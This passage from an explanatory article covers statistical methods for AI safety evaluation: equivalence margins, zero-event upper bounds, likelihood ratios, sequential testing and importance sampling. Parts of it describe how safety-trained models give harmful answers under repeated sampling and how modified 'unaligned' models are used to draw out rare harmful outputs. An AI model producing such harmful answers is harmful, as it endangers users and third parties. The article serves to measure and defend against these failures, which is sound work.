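A ratio margin avoids this problem. The testers might require, for instance, that the new model's harm rate be less than twice the old one's, whatever the old rate was. To test this, they calculate the risk ratio and its upper limit. When events are rare, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is approximately:

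standard error = √(1/a + 1/b)

Here a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups. Suppose the testers send 300,000 requests to each model and get 30 harmful answers from the old one and 33 from the new one:

- The risk ratio is 33/30 = 1.1, and its natural logarithm is 0.095.
- The standard error is √(1/30 + 1/33) = 0.252.
- The upper limit of the 90% interval is exp(0.095 + 1.645 × 0.252) = 1.67.

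The upper limit is below 2, so the new model passes. With a tenth as many requests, the testers might get three harmful answers from each model. The observed risk ratio would be 1, but the upper limit would be about 3.8, so the new model would fail.

The number of events needed can be calculated in advance. For an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test when the two models are equally safe, each model must produce about this many harmful answers:

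events per model = 2 × (2.487 / ln R)²

R is the ratio margin, and 2.487 is the sum of the two z values for a one-sided cut-off of 0.05 and 80% power. The table gives rounded results.

| Ratio margin | Events per model | Requests per model at a 1% harm rate | Requests per model at a 0.01% harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 480 | 48,000 |
| 2 | 26 | 2,600 | 260,000 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 7,500 | 750,000 |
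| 1.25 | 250 | 25,000 | 2.5 million |

Testers need about half a million requests across the two models to rule out a doubling of a harm that occurs once in ten thousand requests. They cannot collect that many for harms that can be studied only with human participants or expert graders.

A ratio also leaves out how much harm is at stake. Doubling the rate from one in a billion to two in a billion may not matter for rude answers, but it could matter for answers that help someone start a pandemic. Testers who choose a ratio margin should also work out how many more harmful answers it would allow in actual use.

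### Two margins for the biology trial

In Hong and colleagues' trial of AI help with laboratory tasks, the 95% interval for the primary risk ratio had an upper limit of 2.62. If the margin is the fivefold increase that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* uses as its example, the trial is reassuring, because 2.62 is well below 5. But if a doubling is already unacceptable, the trial has not ruled out an unacceptable effect. A 90% interval would have an upper limit of about 2.2, which leads to the same conclusions.

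A fivefold margin seems too lenient. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, and five times that is 33%, so AI could enable a third of novices to complete all three core tasks and the result would still be within the margin. Doubling the rate would bring it to about 13%.

The margin would have looked even stranger when the researchers planned the trial. They expected 18.8% for the internet group, and five times that is 94%, so almost no result could have exceeded the margin.

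An absolute margin can become unsuitable when the base rate differs from what researchers expected. Suppose Hong and colleagues had decided to ignore any increase of less than 10 percentage points. A 10-point increase would raise the expected success rate of 18.8% by about half, but it would multiply the observed rate of 6.6% by about two and a half. The trial would have passed, since its interval for the difference extends only 6.9 points in favor of AI. The European Medicines Agency warns that a preset margin may no longer be appropriate if the comparison group performs differently than researchers assumed.

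### Who sets the margin, and when

Statistics can't determine how much extra danger is acceptable. Schuirmann wrote that the limits should be set by experts in medicine and drug science, "not by the statistician!" Under an earlier guideline from the European Medicines Agency, researchers should state the margin in the study protocol and justify it on both clinical and statistical grounds.

Lakens explains that regulators often set margins for drugs but that psychology has few agreed standards. When researchers have no theoretical or practical reason for a particular margin, he suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. With 100 people per group, for example, a study has 80% power to establish equivalence within about 0.41 standard deviations. He argues that a very wide margin at least makes it obvious how little a small study can rule out.

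This is a sensible way to describe what a study can show, but it would be a bad rule for AI safety. A company that spent less on testing would get a more lenient margin, and the company has a commercial interest in passing. It would be better for a regulator advised by experts on the particular danger to set the margin, because that means deciding how much risk other people should bear.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* says that researchers with a non-significant result should run an equivalence test using policy-relevant limits they set in advance. It proposes that national AI safety institutes run a secure registration system, with independent review of each study's methods before data collection. Secrecy matters because a public protocol for testing whether AI helps people with weapons could be useful to an attacker.

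Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data, because every finite interval fits inside some margin. After seeing an upper limit of 2.62, a researcher could announce that only a tripling of risk matters and declare the AI safe. The 5% limit on false conclusions would no longer apply, because the researcher would have chosen a wider margin if the result had been worse.

Researchers who did not set a margin can still report an exclusion bound, which states how large an effect the data rule out without claiming that anything smaller is negligible. Zhang and Yang (2026) reported one in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a study of why newer versions of AI models that grade research proposals often give different scores from older ones. In one test, they gave both versions of a model the same background facts to see if this would narrow the gap. The gap changed by 0.060 standard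 deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Zhang and Yang calculated the exclusion bound by finding the smallest margin that would have contained the whole 90% interval. It was 0.143, so they reported that the data excluded effects of 0.143 standard deviations or more. For another non-significant result, the bound was 0.427. They considered this too wide to support a claim of no effect and called the result inconclusive.

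Safety reports would be more useful if they always included such bounds, because readers who disagree about the margin could each apply their own. Hong and colleagues give a similar bound when they write that their data exclude an average uplift above 2.6-fold for a single task. That bound comes from their pooled Bayesian model, so its reliability depends on the model's assumptions.

### Equivalence claims about compressed models

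Developers often compress a model to run on cheaper hardware, for example by storing its internal numbers less precisely, and they tend to describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. Singh found no case where a numerical margin was stated in advance or where the individual task answers behind the claim were released.

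Before starting the study, Singh ruled out the usual mistake by stating in its registration that "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence." Any safety team could make the same commitment with no extra work.

In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of the same model answered 1,000 math problems, and their scores were only 0.58 points apart. But on 17.66% of the problems, one version was right and the other was wrong. Each version was right in about half of these cases, which is why their scores were so close. In a safety test, two models could likewise give the same number of harmful answers but to different requests.

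When two models answer the same questions, the required number of questions depends on how often they disagree:

n = (zα + zβ)² × d / m²

Here d is the share of questions on which only one of the models is right, and m is the margin. For d = 0.1766 and a margin of 2 points, Singh calculates that 80% power requires 2,730 questions, almost three times as many as the comparison used.

Singh's figure of 2,730 questions is too low for a full equivalence test. Each one-sided test has an 80% chance of success, but the chance of passing both is only about 60%. Lakens's formula for equivalence tests allows for this by using a zβ of 1.282 instead of 0.842, which raises the requirement to about 3,780 questions. Singh's figure is correct for a non-inferiority test, which has only one limit.

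Both figures also assume that the true difference is zero. If one version were really 1 point worse, the study would need about four times as many questions as Singh's figure to distinguish that difference from a 2-point margin. Halving the margin from 2 points to 1 has the same effect. For a typical compressed model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it raises Singh's requirement from 2,164 questions to 8,656.

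### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor can also measure support for a null hypothesis. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If the data are ten times as probable when AI has no effect as when it has a specified effect, the Bayes factor is 10 in favor of no effect.

In the biology trial, four of the nine people who completed all three core tasks were in the AI group. This split is about 2.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the chance of success, which is weak evidence against a doubling. It is more than 30 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it increases the chance fivefold, which is strong evidence against an effect that large.

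The Bayes factor therefore depends on the alternative hypothesis that researchers choose, much as an equivalence test depends on the margin. Researchers usually spread the alternative over a range of possible effects. If the range includes many implausibly large effects, the null hypothesis will look better by comparison, even when the data are compatible with a smaller effect that would still be dangerous.

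Lakens considers the two methods complementary and says researchers can report both. An equivalence test limits how often researchers wrongly declare a difference negligible, while a Bayes factor shows how much the data should shift belief between two hypotheses. Only the equivalence test directly checks whether the data rule out effects larger than the margin.

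## What zero events in n trials establishes

Equivalence tests and Bayes factors usually compare two groups, but many safety reports cover one model and record only that it did nothing dangerous. With zero events, the ordinary formula for a confidence interval gives a range of 0% to 0%, but testers can instead calculate an exact upper confidence limit for the base rate.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

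If the base rate is p, one trial is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives a simpler version of the bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983.

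The table applies both versions to three clean results. The last column multiplies the exact bound by a million uses a day.

| Result | Exact upper bound | 3/n | Events a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 5.82% | 6.00% | about 58,000 |
| 0 of 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% | about 5,700 |
| 0 of 10,000 | 0.0300% | 0.0300% | about 300 |

A model that passes all 520 AdvBench prompts could still give about 5,700 harmful answers a day if it received a million requests like those in the test. That is the upper limit at 95% confidence, not an estimate, and the true number could be zero. To get the limit below one harmful answer a day, testers would need about three million trials without a harmful answer.

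Most requests to a real service are harmless. If one in a thousand were harmful, the same bound would allow about six harmful answers a day. This calculation also assumes that users' harmful requests resemble the ones in the test. Kaur points out that without some such assumption, a clean test puts no limit on harm in actual use, because all the harm could come from kinds of requests that the test left out. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts scored 0.18 for textual similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary users, however, so the comparison does not show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

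Surgeons face the same problem with complications they have never seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises them to keep the rule of three in mind whenever a study reports a complication rate of zero.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand give the example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's. The old agent would have a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the new agent's result is weak evidence about which is safer.

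The figure of 3 applies to a one-sided 95% bound. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at the upper end, so its upper bound is about 3.7/n, or 0.71% for 0 of 520. For 99% confidence, the one-sided bound is about 4.6/n. A report that gives an upper bound therefore needs to include the confidence level and whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided.

### Priors matter more when there are no events

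The exact bound does not give the probability that the base rate is below 0.57%. To calculate that probability, researchers need a prior, which describes what they believed about the rate before the test.

A common choice of prior is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b act roughly like counts of earlier events and earlier clean trials. After n clean trials, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n).

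Researchers who want to add as little of their own opinion as possible often use a "noninformative" prior. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. The table shows upper bounds that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below.

| Result | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
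|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 5.70% | 3.75% |
| 0 of 520 | 0.573% | 0.369% |
| 0 of 10,000 | 0.0300% | 0.0192% |

The uniform prior gives almost the same answer as the rule of three, and the Jeffreys prior gives a bound about a third lower. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found that only two of the common noninformative priors agree with the rule. The choice between these priors would hardly matter if there were many events. But when there are none, a Beta(a, a) prior with a small enough a can make the bound arbitrarily close to zero, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. They conclude that nobody can call the analysis objective when respectable noninformative priors disagree this much.

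Winkler and colleagues also object that both priors in the table are unrealistic, because they give a 50% probability to rates above 50%, which no radiologist would believe about a contrast agent. They prefer a prior based on what is already known. For the new agent, they set the average risk at the old agent's 0.15% and gave a 95% probability to a risk below 0.75%. After 167 patients with no events, the upper limit fell to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the 1.8% given by the rule of three.

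Most of that difference comes from the prior. The fitted beta distribution, Beta(0.042, 27.96), gives about a two-thirds probability to a risk below one in a million. Someone who expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one would not believe that. The prior was fitted to plausible statements about the average and the upper limit, but it also implied this further claim, which nobody had made. An AI company that used an informative prior could introduce an unintended assumption in the same way, so it should publish the whole prior and show how the answer changes under others.

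The upper bound on a false-positive rate can be the less cautious estimate, because it makes a positive result seem less likely to be real. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate were at the rule-of-three limit of 3/13,000, the chance that she had the disorder would be just under 2%. With the average rate from an informative prior, it was about 5%. Similarly, if an automated monitor has never raised a false alarm and staff assume the highest plausible false-alarm rate when it first goes off, they could underestimate the chance that the alarm is real.

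Another mistake is to assume that after n clean trials, the next n will contain at most three events. Tuyl and colleagues reject three as a limit on events in a future sample. With a uniform prior and a large n, the chance of more than three is about 6%, because the rate is uncertain and the next count also varies by chance.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

A company deciding whether to release a model often wants to choose between two possibilities, an acceptable harm rate and an elevated one. Kaur measures how much a clean result helps with this choice by using a likelihood ratio, which is a Bayes factor for two exact rates, with the elevated rate on top. Suppose the elevated rate is 0.1%, the acceptable rate is 0.05%, and the model passes all 520 prompts:

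1. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance of a clean result is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%.
2. If the rate is 0.05%, the chance is 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77.1%.
3. The likelihood ratio is 59.4/77.1, or 0.77.

In general, with an elevated rate pᵤ and an acceptable rate pₛ:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

Researchers update the odds of elevated risk by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, so it would be no evidence. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now lower the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 44%.

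The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common harms. The table also shows what the likelihood ratio would have been if the model had given exactly one harmful answer. Ratios below 1 favor the acceptable rate, and ratios above 1 favor the elevated rate.

| Elevated and acceptable rates | Ratio for no harmful answers | Ratio for one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.073 | 0.15 |
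| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the first row, a clean result multiplies the odds of the acceptable rate over the elevated one by about 14. Kaur emphasizes that this is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, and measured in bits it is 1.4 times as strong. But in this row a single failure is also evidence of safety, because a model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so one is fewer than expected. The second row is a better illustration, because there a single failure is weak evidence of danger and a clean result is stronger evidence of safety.

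With 520 prompts and an acceptable rate half the elevated one, a clean result and a single harmful answer are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 0.13%. Below that rate, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result. For very rare harms, a clean result is almost no evidence, while one harmful answer still doubles the odds that the risk is elevated. A harmful answer that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can produce it, whereas no number of clean trials can prove that it can't.

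### Sample sizes and the cost of a miss

Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean trials needed to bring the likelihood ratio down to a chosen threshold, τ (tau):

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]

The table below gives Kaur's results for four elevated rates, again with an acceptable rate of half the elevated rate. The second row uses a different standard, the exact bound in reverse, under which a model with the elevated rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result.

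| Standard | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of elevated risk halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance of passing at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench is large enough to meet the first three standards for a harm rate of 1%, and none of them for 0.1%.

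Kaur derives the threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let O be the odds of elevated risk before the test. Releasing the model is the better choice if the odds after the test are no higher than 1/L. Those odds are O multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the ratio has to be no higher than:

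τ = 1 / (L × O)

If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds, τ is 0.01 and the last row of the table applies. If an unsafe release is 10,000 times as bad, τ is 0.0001, which only doubles the number of trials needed. A harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many trials. The rarity of the most dangerous behaviors therefore makes testing much harder than their severity does.

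The table shows how strong a clean result would be as evidence, but not how likely an acceptable model is to get one. With these rates, if a test were large enough for a clean result to cut the odds a hundredfold, even an acceptable model would be expected to give several harmful answers and would have only about a 1% chance of giving none. A company that accepted only clean results would reject nearly every acceptable model, or be tempted to keep testing new versions until one passed by chance. For large tests, it makes more sense to decide in advance how many events to tolerate.

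### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Kaur uses the same formula to prove that for sufficiently rare harms, no feasible test can produce a clean result that meets the threshold. If testers can run at most N trials and the acceptable rate is r times the elevated one, the lowest elevated rate they can test for is approximately:

lowest rate = −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)]

With 100,000 trials and r = 0.5, the limit is about 1 in 72,000 if the threshold halves the odds, and about 1 in 11,000 if it cuts them a hundredfold.

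The theorem assumes a fixed limit on trials, approximately independent trials, and an unchanging rule for scoring an answer as harmful. Since the proof only rearranges the sample-size formula, "impossible" means that the required number of trials exceeds the limit. Kaur does not claim that any category of weapons help actually requires that many trials.

Each assumption also suggests a way around the limit. Cheaper runs let testers raise N. A stricter scoring rule that counts borderline answers raises the rate, but it measures a broader and perhaps less serious behavior. The most promising option is a better method of eliciting the behavior. In Kaur's illustration, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that.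 Kaur invented those success rates, and they would be hard to measure for a real campaign. Kaur considers the most important open question about the theorem to be how well such methods work for very rare harms.

### Allowing some events, and stopping early

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) uses a one-sided test. The null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at a dangerous task at a rate of at least p₀, a safety threshold. Testers run n trials and count k successes. They can conclude that the rate is below p₀ only if k or fewer successes would be unlikely at a rate of p₀. As in an equivalence test, a small or careless study therefore fails to show safety.

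The exact test requires the following for a threshold of 1% and a cut-off of 0.05. The last two columns show how often a model would pass if its true rate were well below the threshold or only half of it.

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at 0.1% | Chance of passing at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

Allowing one success costs 174 more trials but greatly reduces the chance of failing a model that is ten times safer than the threshold.

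To account for testing several capabilities at once, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the Bonferroni correction or the related Simes method. Here the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, so a correction makes it harder to claim safety rather than hiding a danger. It also adds fairly few trials. With ten capabilities, a Bonferroni correction raises the number of event-free trials required per capability from 299 to 528.

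They also propose a sequential test, in which testers check the result after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald developed the underlying method, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the formulas. Testers choose two rates, such as a dangerous 1% and a safe 0.1%, and keep a running score:

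- Each clean trial adds ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.009.
- Each success at the dangerous task subtracts ln(10), or about 2.303.
- If the score reaches ln(0.8/0.05), or 2.773, testers conclude that the rate is below 1%.
- If it falls to ln(0.2/0.95), or −1.558, they stop without that conclusion.

The two limits are set for a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model with a 1% rate and a 20% chance of failing one with a 0.1% rate. A model with no successes passes after 307 trials. One success in roughly the first 82 trials ends the test. If the first success comes later, the test continues, but the model needs about 254 clean trials beyond the original 307 to pass.

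By our calculation, a model with a 0.1% rate would need about 330 trials on average and pass about 89% of the time. A fixed test with similar power needs 473, so the saving is about 30%. A model with a 1% rate would need only about 140, since most such models fail early. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% on average when the capability is truly absent. These savings help if each trial takes an expert's time, but they don't change how the required number of trials grows as the threshold falls. A run with no events still has to last about 300 trials for a threshold of 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

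Testers have to set the limits in advance. If they run an ordinary fixed-size test but stop as soon as the result looks good, they will wrongly clear dangerous models more often than the stated 5%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims.

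### The older debate about ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Aviation authorities require critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

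They asked how much confidence failure-free testing could give in software that has to be this reliable. For an observer with no useful prior belief, they derived a simple formula. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. To get the same chance for a billion hours, engineers would first have to test for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years on one machine.

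A strong prior belief can make up for missing tests, but then the conclusion comes mostly from the belief. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer sees software run for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The observer would have needed to put that chance at about 46% before the test began.

A good record with earlier products doesn't add much evidence that the next one will be safe. Under a uniform prior, a development method that has succeeded in all n trials has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding next time. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%. Safety training that had worked on ten previous models would deserve about the same confidence, and less if the next model were very different.

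When engineers fix a fault, the software is no longer quite the version they tested, and the fix may have introduced a new fault. AI developers change their models all the time, so they can rarely combine clean trials from many versions without assuming that each update was harmless.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini said that their basic message still held, but denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests possible, so the main doubt had moved to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that judged the results could be trusted. The same doubts apply to AI tests that use an automated grader. A company can run 100,000 prompts fairly cheaply, but the resulting bound of 0.003% covers only the harmful answers that the grader would catch.

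### What limited prior knowledge can add

Littlewood and Strigini's result leaves an assessor with a choice between ignoring prior knowledge and describing it with a complete distribution that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the worst result among all priors that fit those beliefs.

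Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) applied this to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND had calculated 275 million miles by the classical method, which here means applying the rule of three to that death rate.

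Zhao and colleagues supposed that the engineers had aimed for cars 100 times safer than human drivers. The only important belief an assessor had to supply was the probability, θ (theta), that they had succeeded. With no deaths, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the engineering goal, ε, and the rest just above the claimed limit, p. The number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is then approximately:

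n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. This is Kaur's likelihood ratio again, with the goal as the acceptable rate and the claimed limit as the elevated rate.

With 90% prior confidence, the cars need 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. With 10%, they need 476 million. For an AI model with a goal of 0.01% and a claimed limit of 0.1%, the formula gives these numbers of clean trials:

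| Prior confidence that the model meets the goal | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| No prior used (exact bound) | 2,995 |

Limited prior knowledge can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if the assessor was already fairly confident. No number of miles without a death can justify claiming a death rate below the engineering goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it. Even one death removes much of the advantage. For a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the cars would then need to drive 3.88 billion miles, more than three times the requirement under a uniform prior.

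They also calculated how a clean record for one version of the software affects the testing the next version needs. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles, and if only 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's requirement because the assessor's 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the old version.

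*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes the assumptions further by extending the approach to tests that may not be independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

For AI models, the hard part is justifying θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on evidence such as checks of simple backup systems that can stop the car if the main software fails. An AI company could make a similar argument for ordinary code that blocks certain actions, such as sending money without approval. It would be much harder to defend 90% confidence that safety training had reduced the rate of answers that help with weapons to one in 10,000, because nobody can yet verify a trained model that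 way.

### What a report of a zero count should state

A reported "0%" may not mean that there were no events. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero or near-zero results from several AI developers and points out that a percentage without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't identify an exact count. Four harmful answers in 1,000 also round to 0%, but they give an upper bound of about 0.9%, three times the bound for no harmful answers in 1,000.

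The audit also found denominators that counted different things. An OpenAI result counted repeated attempts at one task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, each with 30 attempts. In a report on Google's Gemini, each challenge had 5 to 30 attempts, depending on its complexity, and counted as solved if at least one succeeded. None of these counts can simply be used as n in the formula for independent trials.

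Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact number of trials. Kaur proposes a 22-line template for such reports, to be completed for each category of harm. Its most important items for a zero count are:

- the behavior that testers looked for, how they tried to bring it out, and what they counted as an event
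- the exact number of events and trials, in the same unit, and the number of attempts per prompt or task
- how similar the trials were to one another, with a second upper bound that allows for this if it matters
- the upper bound, its confidence level, and whether it is one-sided
- the rates the test was meant to tell apart, the likelihood ratio, and the threshold it had to meet
- how often the same procedure detects the behavior in a model known to have it
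- how closely the test resembles actual use

Testers should also report any rule for stopping early, any earlier versions that failed, and any prior they used. They should fix the thresholds before testing begins, as they would an equivalence margin.

For a clean result on AdvBench, the statistical part could read: "The model gave no harmful answers to 520 harmful requests, with one answer per request. If the requests were independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%, or 5,700 harmful answers per million such requests. The result is strong evidence against a rate of 1%, but it barely distinguishes 0.1% from 0.05%."

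## Estimating rare behavior without waiting for it

A model that refuses all 520 requests in a test, each sent once, may still comply when users send the same requests again, because language models choose their words partly at random. Testers can look for such cases by sampling many more answers. They can also use rare-event estimation, which estimates a small probability with fewer samples than waiting for the event would take.

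### What repeated sampling reveals

Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They first collected one "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model picks the most probable next word at every step. They then drew 10,000 answers to each request with ordinary random sampling. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
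|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232, which is 74% of the requests, not of the answers. A model that almost always refuses could produce these figures, because a request that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 times on average has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 10,000 tries.

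The judge's mistakes matter at this scale too. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge wrongly flagged safe answers less often than that, at least for that model.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a short test with a long one. Both ran four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) on about 225 prompts, five from each risk category of the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. The short test drew three answers per prompt at temperature 0. (Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and 0 is the least random.) The long test drew 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

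In the short test, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. In the long test, failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models that scored similarly in the short one. In a separate run on Gemma, the failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. These failures include incoherent answers as well as harmful ones.

Short tests do not systematically underestimate a model's average failure rate, contrary to Broadwater's conclusion. Three answers per prompt give a noisier estimate, but not a lower one on average. The main weakness of short tests is that they miss intermittent failures, as did the single-run audits Khurdi studied. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three times in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 times in a row.

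### Importance sampling

Repeated sampling quickly takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues needed more than three million answers per model. If a request has a harm rate of one in a million, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 answers to it will include no harmful ones.

Importance sampling avoids most of this cost. The researchers draw answers from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The estimate of the original model's harm rate is:

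estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

- k is the number of answers drawn from the modified model.
- h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge considers answer xᵢ harmful, and 0 if not.
- p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would give exactly this answer.
- q(xᵢ) is the same probability for the modified model.

Researchers can calculate p even for an answer that the original model would almost never give. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.

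Suppose only two answers to a request are harmful, A and B.

| Answer | Probability in the original model | Probability in the modified model | Weight (p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00002 | 0.04 | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.00008 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

The original model's true harm rate is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 draws from the modified model, researchers can expect A about 20 times and B about 40 times. Those counts give an estimate of (20 × 0.0005 + 40 × 0.001)/500 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. The estimate's standard error is about 13% of the true rate. Sampling directly from the original model would take about 625,000 answers to reach the same precision.

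Suppose the researchers choose a worse modified model, which gives answer A with probability 0.12 but answer B with probability only 0.000008, a tenth of its probability in the original. The weight of A is now about 0.00017 and the weight of B is 10. In 500 draws, the researchers will probably see A about 60 times and B not at all, so their estimate will be about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. It will look about as precise as the good estimate because every harmful answer they saw had the same weight. In about 0.4% of such studies, B will turn up and push the estimate to about 200 times the true rate. The method is still correct on average, but almost every study gives an estimate that is much too low.

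Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that no calculation on the observed weights can rule this out, because the harmful answers that would reveal the problem are missing from the sample. A modified model therefore has to misbehave both often and in the same variety of ways as the original.

### How accurate the estimates are

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 draws were enough to estimate harm rates of about 1 in 10,000. The saving is much smaller than in the example with two harmful answers because real answers can be harmful in many ways and their importance weights vary widely.

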